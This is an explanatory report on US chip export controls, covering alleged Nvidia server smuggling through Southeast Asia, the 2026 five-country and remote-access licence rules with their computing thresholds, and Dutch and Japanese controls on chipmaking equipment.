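The next check is a physical inspection. Prosecutors allege that the defendants prepared for this by placing thousands of non-working dummy servers where Company-1 was supposed to be keeping the real ones. Supermicro's auditors visited in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the US Commerce Department, surveillance cameras allegedly recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial numbers, then moving them onto the dummies and their boxes. Switching on a few randomly chosen machines would have exposed the dummies at once, but an inspector who only counted boxes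 and read serial numbers would have found nothing wrong.

Other inspections are meant to check that equipment was installed properly. According to an account quoted by Epoch AI, a broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance maker, and the order was big enough that Nvidia staff visited the site for such a check.

The staff who check orders work for companies that want to sell. Members of Supermicro's compliance team raised concerns about suspicious orders. Liaw allegedly pressed them to "speed up their compliance review", Gulf News reports. Delaying a large order costs the company revenue that quarter, while the harm from a diverted server falls on others and may never be discovered.

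Nvidia sells chips and boards to server makers, which sell to cloud companies and resellers, which may sell again. Huang testified that diversion was hard to control because the leak probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). This fairly describes the Supermicro route, but it is a weaker defence in Megaspeed's case, because Epoch AI understood that Megaspeed had bought partly from Nvidia directly.

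Refusing a particular customer is the last resort, and it stops only orders placed in that customer's name. Supermicro blocked Megaspeed in late February 2025, and Nvidia did so in June. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports the indictment's allegation that, between those dates, Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the compliance process, and Liaw asked him to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company instead. Inquisitr produces its stories with AI tools, so this account needs some caution. If it is accurate, the block worked as designed, and the buyers looked for another company to order through.

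### Why the same places recur

Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and Hong Kong appear in case after case, for different reasons.

Much of the world's server industry is in Taiwan, so a shipment of Nvidia chips there is unremarkable. Supermicro's servers passed through the company's own premises in Taiwan. Malaysia has a boom in data centres, particularly in Johor, across the strait from Singapore, so a young company that orders thousands of servers for delivery to Malaysia might really be building one. The same order for a country without a data-centre industry would invite questions.

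Companies use Singapore to incorporate, borrow and send invoices. Nvidia's annual report for the financial year to January 2025 attributed about 18% of its revenue to customers billed in Singapore, although less than 2% came from goods shipped there. Companies often buy through a Singaporean office for good commercial reasons, but this also makes sellers used to billing a buyer in one country and delivering to another, which is the arrangement a smuggler needs.

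Hong Kong plays a different part because American export rules treat it as China. Chips cannot lawfully go there without a licence, so listing it as the destination on an order form would not disguise a sale. It is useful instead for payment and for the last stage of the journey. In the ALX case, prosecutors said the company shipped to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia but received payment from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China.

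None of these governments is obliged to enforce American law. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs states in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that the country does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. It expects companies to take such controls into account, however, and does not condone the use of Singapore to get round them by fraud.

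Singapore therefore prosecutes such cases as fraud. On 27 February 2025 it charged three men with fraud by false representation, over what they had told suppliers about the final users of servers. Epoch AI's table lists one of them, Li Ming, with about 5,600 chips worth $140 million, and Aperia, a cloud company where the other two had worked, with about 10,000 chips worth $250 million. The charge depends on a lie to the seller, so it would be hard to bring against a buyer who told the seller nothing false and then sent the servers to China.

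The approach is also hard to apply in practice, because the Singapore police can't prove that somebody lied to an American manufacturer without knowing what the manufacturer was told, and the records are mostly in the United States. Singapore began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025, on its own initiative, over possible false declarations in buying servers. It asked for information about Supermicro that year and has received only limited help, according to Koh (2026), *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*. In November 2026 the authorities announced that they had insufficient evidence against Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed director, but barred her from returning because she had given the police inaccurate information. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

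The United States and Singapore have sometimes cooperated. The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026) reports a joint visit. But Singapore has had difficulty getting evidence from the United States, which complicates the usual complaint that transit countries are not doing enough.

Malaysia's written rules go further. In July 2025, its trade ministry began requiring a permit and at least 30 days' notice to export American AI chips or move them through the country. It used the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, which has a catch-all clause for goods that are not on the ordinary control list. Smugglers who ship in unmarked boxes will not apply for a permit, so the rule mainly gives customs officers a domestic law they can use to seize chips and charge the people responsible. So far, the United States and Singapore have brought the prosecutions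 in the main cases.

### The five-country licence requirement

The United States responded by requiring permission earlier on the route. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. The same rule restored licence requirements for a larger set of countries already of concern, including Vietnam and several Gulf states.

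According to Morrison Foerster, the licence requirement applies to shipments "to or within" the five countries. If a company like Company-1 hands servers to a broker at a warehouse in Malaysia, the transfer now needs a licence even though nothing has crossed a border. Before November, investigators had to show that the parties knew the goods were going on to China.

The rule exempts buyers headquartered in the United States, including the foreign subsidiaries of American parents. Exporters must report these transactions but don't have to ask permission first. Servers already in transit when the rule appeared have a conditional 30-day grace period, so some could still arrive under the old terms until about 19 December. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

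The exemption is understandable because making Amazon, Google and Microsoft wait for a licence for each delivery would slow down the American companies that the policy is supposed to favour. All three have data centres in Southeast Asia or are building them, and they have a great deal to lose by diverting chips. But an American headquarters doesn't guarantee that a buyer is low-risk, since the fake estate agent in Tampa and the three-person company in California were also American businesses. Much will depend on how strictly BIS defines a qualifying buyer, and on whether anybody compares the exporters' reports with the machines actually in the data centres.

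### Will the trade stop or move?

If a buyer needs a licence, the rule means that a false end user must now convince BIS before the servers ship, as well as a manufacturer that is keen to sell. A false statement on the application is a crime under American law. BIS can also see applications from every manufacturer, so it might notice that a company was ordering more servers from three suppliers than its building could hold, which none of the three could see alone.

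But BIS could receive the same forged papers that Supermicro did. Officials reading an application in Washington can't tell what is in a warehouse in Johor any better than a compliance team can. Whether BIS has enough staff to find out is a separate problem.

Smugglers can also move to countries outside the new requirement. Japan is one, and Liaw allegedly considered using a Japanese company within months of Megaspeed being blocked. Taiwan is another, although the Supermicro servers passed through there. Judging by the small cases, a new front for a few hundred chips may need only a company name and a freight forwarder.

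A scheme on Company-1's scale is harder to move to another country. It needs a buyer that can plausibly order 10,000 servers, and so a country where people are building data centres of that size. It also needs storage, finance and a shipping company that asks no questions. Fewer places now offer all this without an American licence requirement, and some of them, such as Japan, have stricter export controls of their own. Small traders could ship more if the premium in China rises. But replacing even the $510 million that allegedly went through in a few weeks would take about 40 consignments of 400 chips each, and each consignment would risk detection.

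The rule will most likely push the small-scale trade elsewhere and reduce the large-scale trade, by an amount that nobody can yet estimate. The rule had been in force for less than three weeks when prosecutors unsealed the Megaspeed charges, which concern earlier shipments. A Chinese company that cannot get a server out of Malaysia may instead be able to leave it there and use it over a network.

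## Can Chinese companies rent abroad the chips they cannot import?

Until November 2026, Chinese companies generally could. A Chinese developer could rent Nvidia's newest chips in a data centre in Malaysia or Japan, send its data over the internet and download the finished model. The chips never entered China, so nobody needed an American licence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called such remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies trying to get round the controls on shipments.

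### Why renting was lawful

American export law governs the movement of goods, software and technical information. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing power over a network fell outside its regulations, and it confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A foreign customer could also run a program on an American server without BIS counting this as an export, unless the customer could download the program or obtain its code.

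A company that trains AI models loses little by renting chips abroad. It wants the model's weights, which take up about a terabyte for a large model, and it can download them in a few hours over an ordinary business internet connection.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 13 January 2026, according to Gear Live. The bill would give BIS explicit authority over remote access to controlled items. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said it would put cloud computing under export law "just like physical chips". The Senate had not voted on its version by the summer.

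An earlier Commerce Department proposal, from January 2024, would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those that were training large models. It would not have applied to an independent Malaysian company with its own Nvidia servers.

BIS first attached a condition about remote users to chip shipments in its January 2026 rule on selling H200s to China. The rule, as printed in the Federal Register, requires the Chinese recipient to screen its users and keep out unauthorised ones. BIS used the same method on a much larger scale in November.

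### Who rented, and how much

Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* describes two rentals of Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200. INF Tech, a Chinese AI company, rented 2,300 of them through a data centre in Indonesia. Tencent, which owns WeChat, obtained 15,000 through the Japanese provider Datasection under contracts worth $1.2 billion. If all these chips were B200s, INF Tech's were equivalent to about 5,200 H100s and Tencent's to about 34,000.

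The total is much harder to establish because nobody publishes a list of tenants. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, the economist Garcia Herrero (2026) estimated that 32% of working data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China through known owners and tenants. In Malaysia and Thailand, the share is more than 45%. If every unidentified tenant were Chinese, the share across the four countries would be 63%. These are shares of all data-centre capacity, so they can't be converted directly into numbers of AI chips.

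ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, appears to be the most important tenant. Bridge and DayOne, the two biggest China-linked operators in Southeast Asia, hold 35% of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators, and Garcia Herrero traces their link to China mainly to ByteDance. Fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion, or 64%, of a loan of nearly $30 billion to ByteDance, reportedly to finance data centres in the region. Southeast Asia accounts for about two-thirds of what Chinese companies rent abroad, but ByteDance also uses data centres in Finland.

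### Chips bought by subsidiaries abroad

A Chinese company can also buy chips through a foreign subsidiary and install them abroad. This differs legally from renting because a Chinese-owned company takes delivery of the chips. BIS has required a licence for such deliveries since 17 November 2023, wherever the subsidiary is.

The AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement made a separate requirement for Chinese subsidiaries unnecessary. After BIS gave up enforcing the rule in May 2025, exporters could argue that no enforceable requirement was left.

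On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance rejecting that argument. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) summarises the agency's position that the 2023 requirement still applied in full. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* described the guidance as closing an opening that the Commerce Department had created a year earlier.

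The dispute affects a year of sales. Suppose a dealer delivered Blackwell servers to a Chinese group's Malaysian subsidiary in September 2025 without a licence. The dealer broke the law if BIS is right, but not if the licence requirement had lapsed. NTD reported that it was unclear how many chips had shipped in that period. Telecom Live's *In an unusual weekend announcement, US tells companies to stop passage* said that hundreds of thousands may have shipped.

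Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim criticised the delay and wanted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to testify about it, according to BTW Media's *Commerce closes AI chip overseas subsidiary loophole*. The guidance did not require data centres to switch off the chips they already had, and suppliers could keep servicing them.

Past rentals are now the subject of a similar dispute. Morrison Foerster warns that the November rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that were already serving Chinese companies remotely.

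### How section 744.24 works

The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. Under this section, a supplier needs a licence to ship chips to a data centre that will provide a Chinese company with a large amount of computing power. The rule still regulates shipments and does not treat remote access itself as an export.

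Section 744.24 covers the listed AI accelerators and computers containing them, anywhere in the world. It counts a customer as Chinese if the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The same test applies to Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo. The exemption for American-owned buyers in the five diversion-risk countries belongs to a separate part of the rule. An American cloud company can therefore send servers to its own site in Malaysia without the five-country licence and still need a licence under section 744.24 if it plans to rent them to ByteDance.

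The supplier needs the licence only if it has "knowledge" of the intended use when it ships. In American export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A server maker can't plead ignorance if its customer has announced a contract with Tencent, though it probably can if it made proper inquiries and received convincing forgeries.

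The section covers a data centre that supplies Chinese customers with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources and balance their workloads as if they were one site. For example, an operator that rents 400 H100s to Tencent at each of two sites would exceed the threshold if it ran them as a single system, although neither site reaches it alone.

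The section also covers chips that are already installed. Under the export regulations, changing how an item is used can count as a "transfer" within a country, even if the item does not move. An operator that imported chips to serve Japanese customers will need a licence before it switches enough of those chips to Chinese customers. This applies even if the operator bought the chips second-hand and played no part in the original export.

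American accelerators built into a larger foreign-made system remain subject to the licence requirement, however small their share of the system's value, because there is no de minimis exception.

The 90-day deadline for data centres that were already above the threshold falls on 17 February 2027. BIS may have chosen to threaten them with future export restrictions because an ordinary prosecution would be harder against an operator that has only continued an existing service, without shipping a chip or changing how its chips are used.

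The section is more lenient than it looks because BIS will review applications case by case. The policy on selling the best chips to China is stricter. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) notes that the January relaxation covered only chips with a TPP below 21,000, and Blackwell chips are well above that. BIS would therefore normally refuse to let Tencent import a B200, but it has promised a case-by-case review of any application to rent Tencent thousands of them in Japan.

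Commercial recommender systems, which choose the next video on a social network or the next product in an online shop, need no licence. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security.

### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a threshold of 12,000,000 is about 758 H100s, or 95 servers of eight chips each.

Nvidia's data sheet for its eight-chip B200 server lists 72,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its tables of numbers. The American rules count operations without the shortcut, which halves the figure to 36,000 trillion for the server, or 4,500 trillion for each chip. Multiplying the per-chip figure, in trillions, by eight bits gives a B200 a TPP of 36,000, so about 333 of them reach the threshold. They would fit in 42 servers drawing roughly 600 kilowatts,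 while a large new data centre draws a hundred megawatts or more. Garcia Herrero considers the threshold low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

The table compares the threshold with some real and hypothetical clusters, counting each Blackwell chip as a B200. The information on the training cluster comes from DeepSeek's technical report for V3, the model it released in December 2024.

| Cluster | Chips | Total TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
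|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold | 758 H100s or 333 B200s | 12 million | 1 |
| DeepSeek's cluster for training V3 | 2,048 H800s | 32 million | 2.7 |
| INF Tech's rental in Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwell chips | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent's rental through Datasection | 15,000 Blackwell chips | 540 million | 45 |
| A training run of 10^26 operations in 23 days | 50,000 H100s | 792 million | 66 |

A developer that stayed just under the threshold would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, even if the chips ran nonstop at full speed. The largest training runs of 2026 probably use more operations than that. For a frontier developer, a single rental below the threshold is useful only for experiments or for serving customers.

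However, 758 H100s would be enough to train a good model of an earlier generation. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which is about five months on that many chips. The threshold is low enough to keep Chinese companies away from the frontier, but it would not stop them from using rented American chips to train models like V3, which was close to the frontier when it came out.

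### Ways round the rule

A company that wanted 50,000 H100s could rent them in 66 lots from 66 unconnected providers, with each lot just under the threshold. Training one model that way would be very slow, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and links between distant sites are far slower than those inside a building. Training methods that need less communication would reduce this problem. The 66 sites might then count as linked, but a provider violates the rule only if it knows about the link, and none would know about the other 65.

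Splitting works much better for running a finished model, because each site can hold its own copy and serve its own users without exchanging data with the others. A Chinese company could spread its customers over dozens of small rentals with little loss of speed, though negotiating with so many providers would be a nuisance.

BIS has also not made clear how it will add up the computing power rented by several customers at one site. Its introduction to the rule refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies". If each customer has its own allowance, ten Chinese tenants could rent 700 H100s apiece in the same building, but if they share one, the second tenant would take the operator over the limit. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to comment to BIS on both the threshold and the counting method. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider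 separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest, so that BIS does not count the sites together.

The licence requirement depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese group could try to avoid it by renting through a new Singapore company whose registered owner is a friendly investor. BIS has tried to anticipate this by requiring data centres and exporters to look into "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the countries concerned. But control can also come from a contract or debt that doesn't appear in a shareholder register. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, for instance, borrowed from Alibaba's Singapore arm and pledged its whole business as collateral, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *Nvidia* (Dubitsky, 2026). Such a lender can have considerable influence over the borrower without being its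 parent company.

**Using chips in the United States.** A sale from a Californian distributor to a data centre in Texas is not an export. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip research company SemiAnalysis, point out that Chinese companies may lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Section 744.24 doesn't change this, because it applies only when there is an export or a transfer abroad. The Remote Access Security Act could change it, since it would give BIS authority over remote access.

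The direct product rule leaves few frontier accelerators outside US jurisdiction, but an operator that no longer needs American suppliers could fill a data center with Huawei chips, which Washington cannot withhold, and rent them to anyone. Garcia Herrero puts the leading Huawei and Cambricon chips at 55% to 75% below the H100 in performance, so replacing one H100 would take between two and four of them. Huawei would also have to export chips that Chinese companies want at home.

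BIS can also put pressure on the operator's government. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, and a lower standing in the American export system. Malaysia exports a great deal to the United States, so it has reason to take this threat seriously.

### How an operator could know its customer

An operator can easily check a company's name, registration and bank account. It can also require the customer to name its ultimate owner and promise not to let anyone else use the machines. These checks would probably catch a large, well-known company such as Tencent if it rented openly. They are weaker against a reseller, which may rent 2,000 chips in its own name and divide them among users the operator never deals with. Section 744.24 also covers indirect access, so the operator has to ask the reseller who its customers are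 and rely on it to answer truthfully.

In Southeast Asia, there is often another company between the owner of a data centre and the people using the chips inside it. Garcia Herrero found that 84% of the region's data-centre capacity is colocation, in which the building's owner provides space, power and cooling for tenants' computers. The owner may know how much electricity a tenant uses but very little about who is using the computers. A tenant that is a cloud company is much better placed to know, but it also earns money from renting computing power to those users.

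The exemption for recommender systems depends on what the customer does with the chips. ByteDance runs some of the world's most heavily used recommenders, and the accelerators suited to that work can also train language models. A provider could try to tell the two uses apart by their network traffic, since training a large model keeps thousands of chips communicating in a regular pattern. It usually can't inspect the programs, because customers pay for privacy and often encrypt their data. A customer could also honestly describe its cluster as a recommender and later use it for something else.

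A remote customer that rents chips by deception has to keep deceiving the operator for as long as it rents, while a smuggler has to deceive an inspector only while the servers are changing hands. The operator can end the service as soon as it finds out, so renting is easier to interrupt than smuggling, provided somebody keeps checking. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly describes restrictions on remote access as a shift from blocking individual shipments to managing the use of computing power over time. Managing use over time takes much more compliance work.

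### Objections and early effects

Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that BIS put the rule into force without first asking for comments. The rule ran to 132 pages, and companies had to comply three days after first seeing it. The BIS press release describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

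The commercial objection is that the rule will hurt American companies' business more than it reduces China's computing power. In another SemiAnalysis article, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, published a week before the rule, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) supported some restrictions on China but warned that badly designed ones would damage American interests. They doubted that politicians had thought through the consequences of legislation on remote access. American investors are also exposed. By Garcia Herrero's count, US private equity firms own four of Southeast Asia's ten largest data-centre operators, and all of these firms were considering a sale.

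The industry reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already ordered, and banks suspended loans for related projects. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports SemiAnalysis's count of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. The total does not separate delays from cancellations, and some of the delayed business could return if BIS grants licences.

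Suppliers have gone further than the rule requires. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia chips told cloud companies they would supply nothing if any of the computing power was for Chinese customers. Nvidia's own earlier policy was to refuse customers that rented more than half their chips to Chinese companies. A seller that refuses all Chinese business doesn't have to work out whether a rental is above 12,000,000 TPP, or whether two sites are linked. While sellers remain this cautious, Chinese companies will also find it much harder to split an order among many small providers, at least those that need new chips.

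Thousands of B300s, a newer Blackwell chip, have come up for resale, many of them intended for data centres with Chinese customers. Asian operators are looking for American tenants instead, and the price of renting a B300 fell by about 7% in a month. This suggests that Chinese demand dropped, though one month of prices is weak evidence. China has threatened countermeasures.

The 17 February deadline will be a harder test, because it applies to chips that Chinese companies are already using. An operator with a long contract and a large bank loan may have to choose between losing its main tenant and losing access to Nvidia's next generation of chips. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond by training their models at home and serving users from abroad. That will require more accelerators inside China. If the developers cannot import enough, Chinese factories will have to make them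 with tools that still come largely from the Netherlands and Japan.

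## What do Dutch and Japanese export rules cover, and what do they leave open?

The Dutch and Japanese governments decide most of what ASML, Tokyo Electron and Nikon may sell to China, because the United States largely exempts Dutch and Japanese toolmakers from its export controls on foreign-made equipment. Both governments tightened their rules in 2023 at American request. They still allow some things that the United States forbids its own companies to do, most importantly repairing machines already in Chinese factories.

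### The Dutch controls since 2019

The Dutch controls began in 2019. Under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). EUV machines were already on the European Union's common control list, so the government could withhold a licence without passing a new law. It has never let ASML ship one to a Chinese customer, according to a Reuters report republished by XM as *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*.

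In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that American officials had told ASML they were concerned China might have an EUV machine anyway. The Dutch trade minister told parliament in July that the authorities had no grounds at present to act on a possible breach (Sjoerdsma (2026), in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*). The minister would not say whether Washington had shared any evidence, so the allegation remains unproven.

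ASML could sell China its DUV machines without a licence until 1 September 2023, when a Dutch regulation took effect. The *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023) applies two tests to a DUV machine.

The first test is resolution, the smallest feature the machine can print. Under the regulation, resolution is the wavelength times 0.25, divided by the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in. A machine meets the test if its resolution is 45 nanometres or less. An immersion machine with 193-nanometre light and an aperture of 1.35 has a resolution of 36 nanometres. A machine without the layer of water has an aperture of at most about 0.93 and a resolution of at best about 52 nanometres, so ASML can sell it without a licence.

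The second test is overlay, which measures how accurately the machine places a new pattern on top of an existing one. Good overlay matters most to foundries that rely on multi-patterning, as China's do. The 2023 regulation covered machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or better, which meant ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion models. It also covered three kinds of deposition machine and the thin films (pellicles) that keep dust off the masks in EUV machines. Computable reported that the new rules also applied to ASM International, a Dutch maker of deposition equipment.

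A licence did not guarantee delivery. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) reports that the Dutch government partly revoked a licence for 2023 shipments of two of these models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. A small number of Chinese customers did not receive machines they expected.

The next extension of the Dutch rules was partly about which government would control exports of two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The United States had claimed control over them in October 2023 because they contain American parts. Its restriction applied only to a limited number of advanced factories, but ASML had to deal with two licensing systems, and members of the Dutch parliament asked what had happened to Dutch sovereignty. The United States would give up its claim once the Netherlands added the machines to its own control list.

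The Netherlands listed both models in September 2024, when Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) added immersion machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres. According to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), the company would apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one for export licences for these two models. ASML called this a technical change and did not expect it to affect its finances. The Dutch requirement covers more factories than the American one did, because it applies to any buyer outside the EU, but the Dutch government has more freedom to grant licences.

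A third round took effect on 1 April 2025. The trade minister, Reinette Klever, said the government saw increased security risks from uncontrolled exports of this equipment (Government of the Netherlands, *Klever*, 2025). The new list (Staatscourant, *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp*, 2025) added more deposition machines, some cleaning machines, inspection machines that can find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller on a patterned wafer, and software that corrects mask patterns for DUV lithography.

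One new entry covers upgrades that let a listed immersion scanner process at least 1% more wafers an hour. Even an improvement that small can matter, because a factory that cannot buy another scanner can still upgrade the ones it has. A 1% improvement to 300 scanners would add as much capacity as three extra scanners.

On 15 November 2025, the EU moved part of the Dutch list onto its common list. This part covers the most precise immersion machines, the pellicles and the deposition machines added in 2023, according to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025). The 1970i and 1980i class and the items added in April 2025 are still only on the Dutch list. A notice in the Staatscourant (2026) later adjusted the Dutch general export licences to reflect the change.

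ASML needs a licence to send any EUV machine outside the EU, any immersion machine from the NXT:2000i onwards, and the NXT:1970i and 1980i. Some older DUV machines need no licence. *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* (van Gerven, 2026) describes ASML's exports of immersion machines to China as only partially restricted, so the licence requirement for the 1980i evidently does not amount to a ban.

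### How The Hague decides, and what EU law allows

Dutch exporters apply to customs for a licence, which the trade minister grants or refuses. The application must name the final destination and the end user, and customs can ask for the sales contract and a statement of what the machine is for. The minister can attach conditions to a licence and can withdraw it later if foreign or security policy requires it.

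None of the Dutch regulations names China. Klever told parliament in October 2024 that officials judge each application by the goods, the stated use and the user (Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Kamminga en Martens-America (beiden VVD)* (2024)). Klever also said the policy was meant to control exports, not restrict them, though the effect may be the same for a Chinese foundry waiting for an EUV machine.

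The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 limits how the Netherlands can control exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Every member state must require a licence for items on the common list, though each decides its own licence applications. Article 9 lets a member state add other items for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used Article 9 for its rules on chipmaking tools, and its official explanation in 2023 accordingly stressed advanced weapons and did not mention keeping a lead in AI.

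Adding items to the EU's common list took longer because the EU had usually followed the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that agrees on export control lists by consensus. Russia is a member and can block changes. The November 2025 additions include items on which Wassenaar members had not agreed. Dutch companies already needed licences for nearly all the added items, so the change mainly extended the requirement to exporters in the other 26 member states.

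The Dutch government also argues that EU law prevents it from copying the American approach. In May 2026 Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Dual-Use Regulation requires policy to be neutral between countries and each application to be judged on its merits (Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026)). On that reading, a rule of normally refusing exports to China would be unlawful. The obstacle may be smaller in practice, since the Dutch have refused EUV machines to China for seven years under the same case-by-case system. They could do the same with immersion machines without changing the law.

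### Japan's 23 items

On 23 July 2023, a few weeks before the Dutch regulation took effect, Japan began to require licences for 23 more types of chipmaking equipment. IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* lists eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) reports that the United States had asked Japan and the Netherlands to follow its October 2022 controls.

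The list reflects what Japanese companies make. No Japanese company sells an EUV scanner, but the list covers the machines Tokyo Electron sells for coating EUV wafers and those Lasertec sells for inspecting EUV masks. It also includes the most precise immersion scanners, which Nikon makes. The only inspection entry was for EUV masks, so it did not cover the machines Chinese factories use to check ordinary wafers. In 2024 Japan added scanning electron microscopes used to examine chips and technology for a newer type of transistor.

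Japan's controls are based on the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which has separate articles for goods and technology. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) grants licences and sets the detailed list by an ordinance that it can amend without a vote in parliament. *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023) dates the draft of the 2023 amendment on chipmaking equipment to 31 March, less than four months before the amendment took effect. The amendment also covers programs designed for the listed machines (Baker McKenzie, *Japanese government imposes additional controls on semiconductor related items*, 2023).

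Like the Dutch regulation, the Japanese ordinance does not single out China. Hogan Lovells' *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect* says that the licensing requirement applies to every destination, with a simpler procedure for 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. China is not on that list, so each sale there needs individual permission from METI. Deloitte's *Japan Enacts New Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Technology* (2023) says that the change followed talks with the United States and the Netherlands on further restricting exports to China.

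### The three systems compared

The American column below shows what applies to American companies and goods. "Advanced plants" are factories in China that make advanced processors or memory.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | Licence for all of China, normally refused | Licence, never granted for China | Licence; Japanese companies supply related machines, not scanners |
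| Immersion DUV | Best machines: all of China. Next class: advanced plants | Licence for both classes, case by case | Licence for the best machines |
| Etching and deposition | Listed machines for all of China; many more for advanced plants | Licence for listed deposition machines and a few etching machines | Licence for three etching and eleven deposition types |
| Inspection | Listed machines for all of China; many more for advanced plants | Licence for the more precise machines since April 2025 | Licence for EUV mask inspection, and for some electron microscopes since 2024 |
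| Servicing | Barred at advanced plants without a licence | No general bar | No general bar |
| Parts | Licence for any American part going to an advanced plant | Licence for parts specially designed for a listed machine | Licence if the part itself is listed |
| Components sold to Chinese toolmakers | Licence for a wide range of items | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Named factories | Entity List, plus any advanced plant, named or not | None; officials consider each buyer | None in the 2023 rules; METI considers each buyer |

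The three lists now cover fairly similar machines. The lower rows differ more, mainly because American law can require a licence based on who the customer is, while the Dutch and Japanese rules depend first on what the product is. If SMIC wants an ordinary deposition machine for a factory that makes 7-nanometre chips, an American company needs a licence because of the factory, but a Japanese company generally does not unless its machine is among the 23 listed types.

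The same difference affects components. A Chinese company trying to build its own scanner needs precise motors, sensors, valves and lenses. The Dutch rules cover components specially designed for a listed machine, and the technology for developing or producing one, so ASML would need a licence to sell the company a set of plans. For general-purpose items such as motors, the United States requires licences in many cases when the buyer makes chipmaking tools, while a Dutch or Japanese supplier only has to check whether the item is on a list.

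### The gap on servicing

The Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' factories to calibrate machines, replace worn parts and prevent breakdowns, ChinaTalk reports. American companies may not do this work at advanced Chinese plants, but Dutch and Japanese companies may, even on machines that they could no longer sell there. For example, the American company Lam Research may not service its own etching machines in a Chinese factory that makes 7-nanometre chips, but ASML may repair its scanners there.

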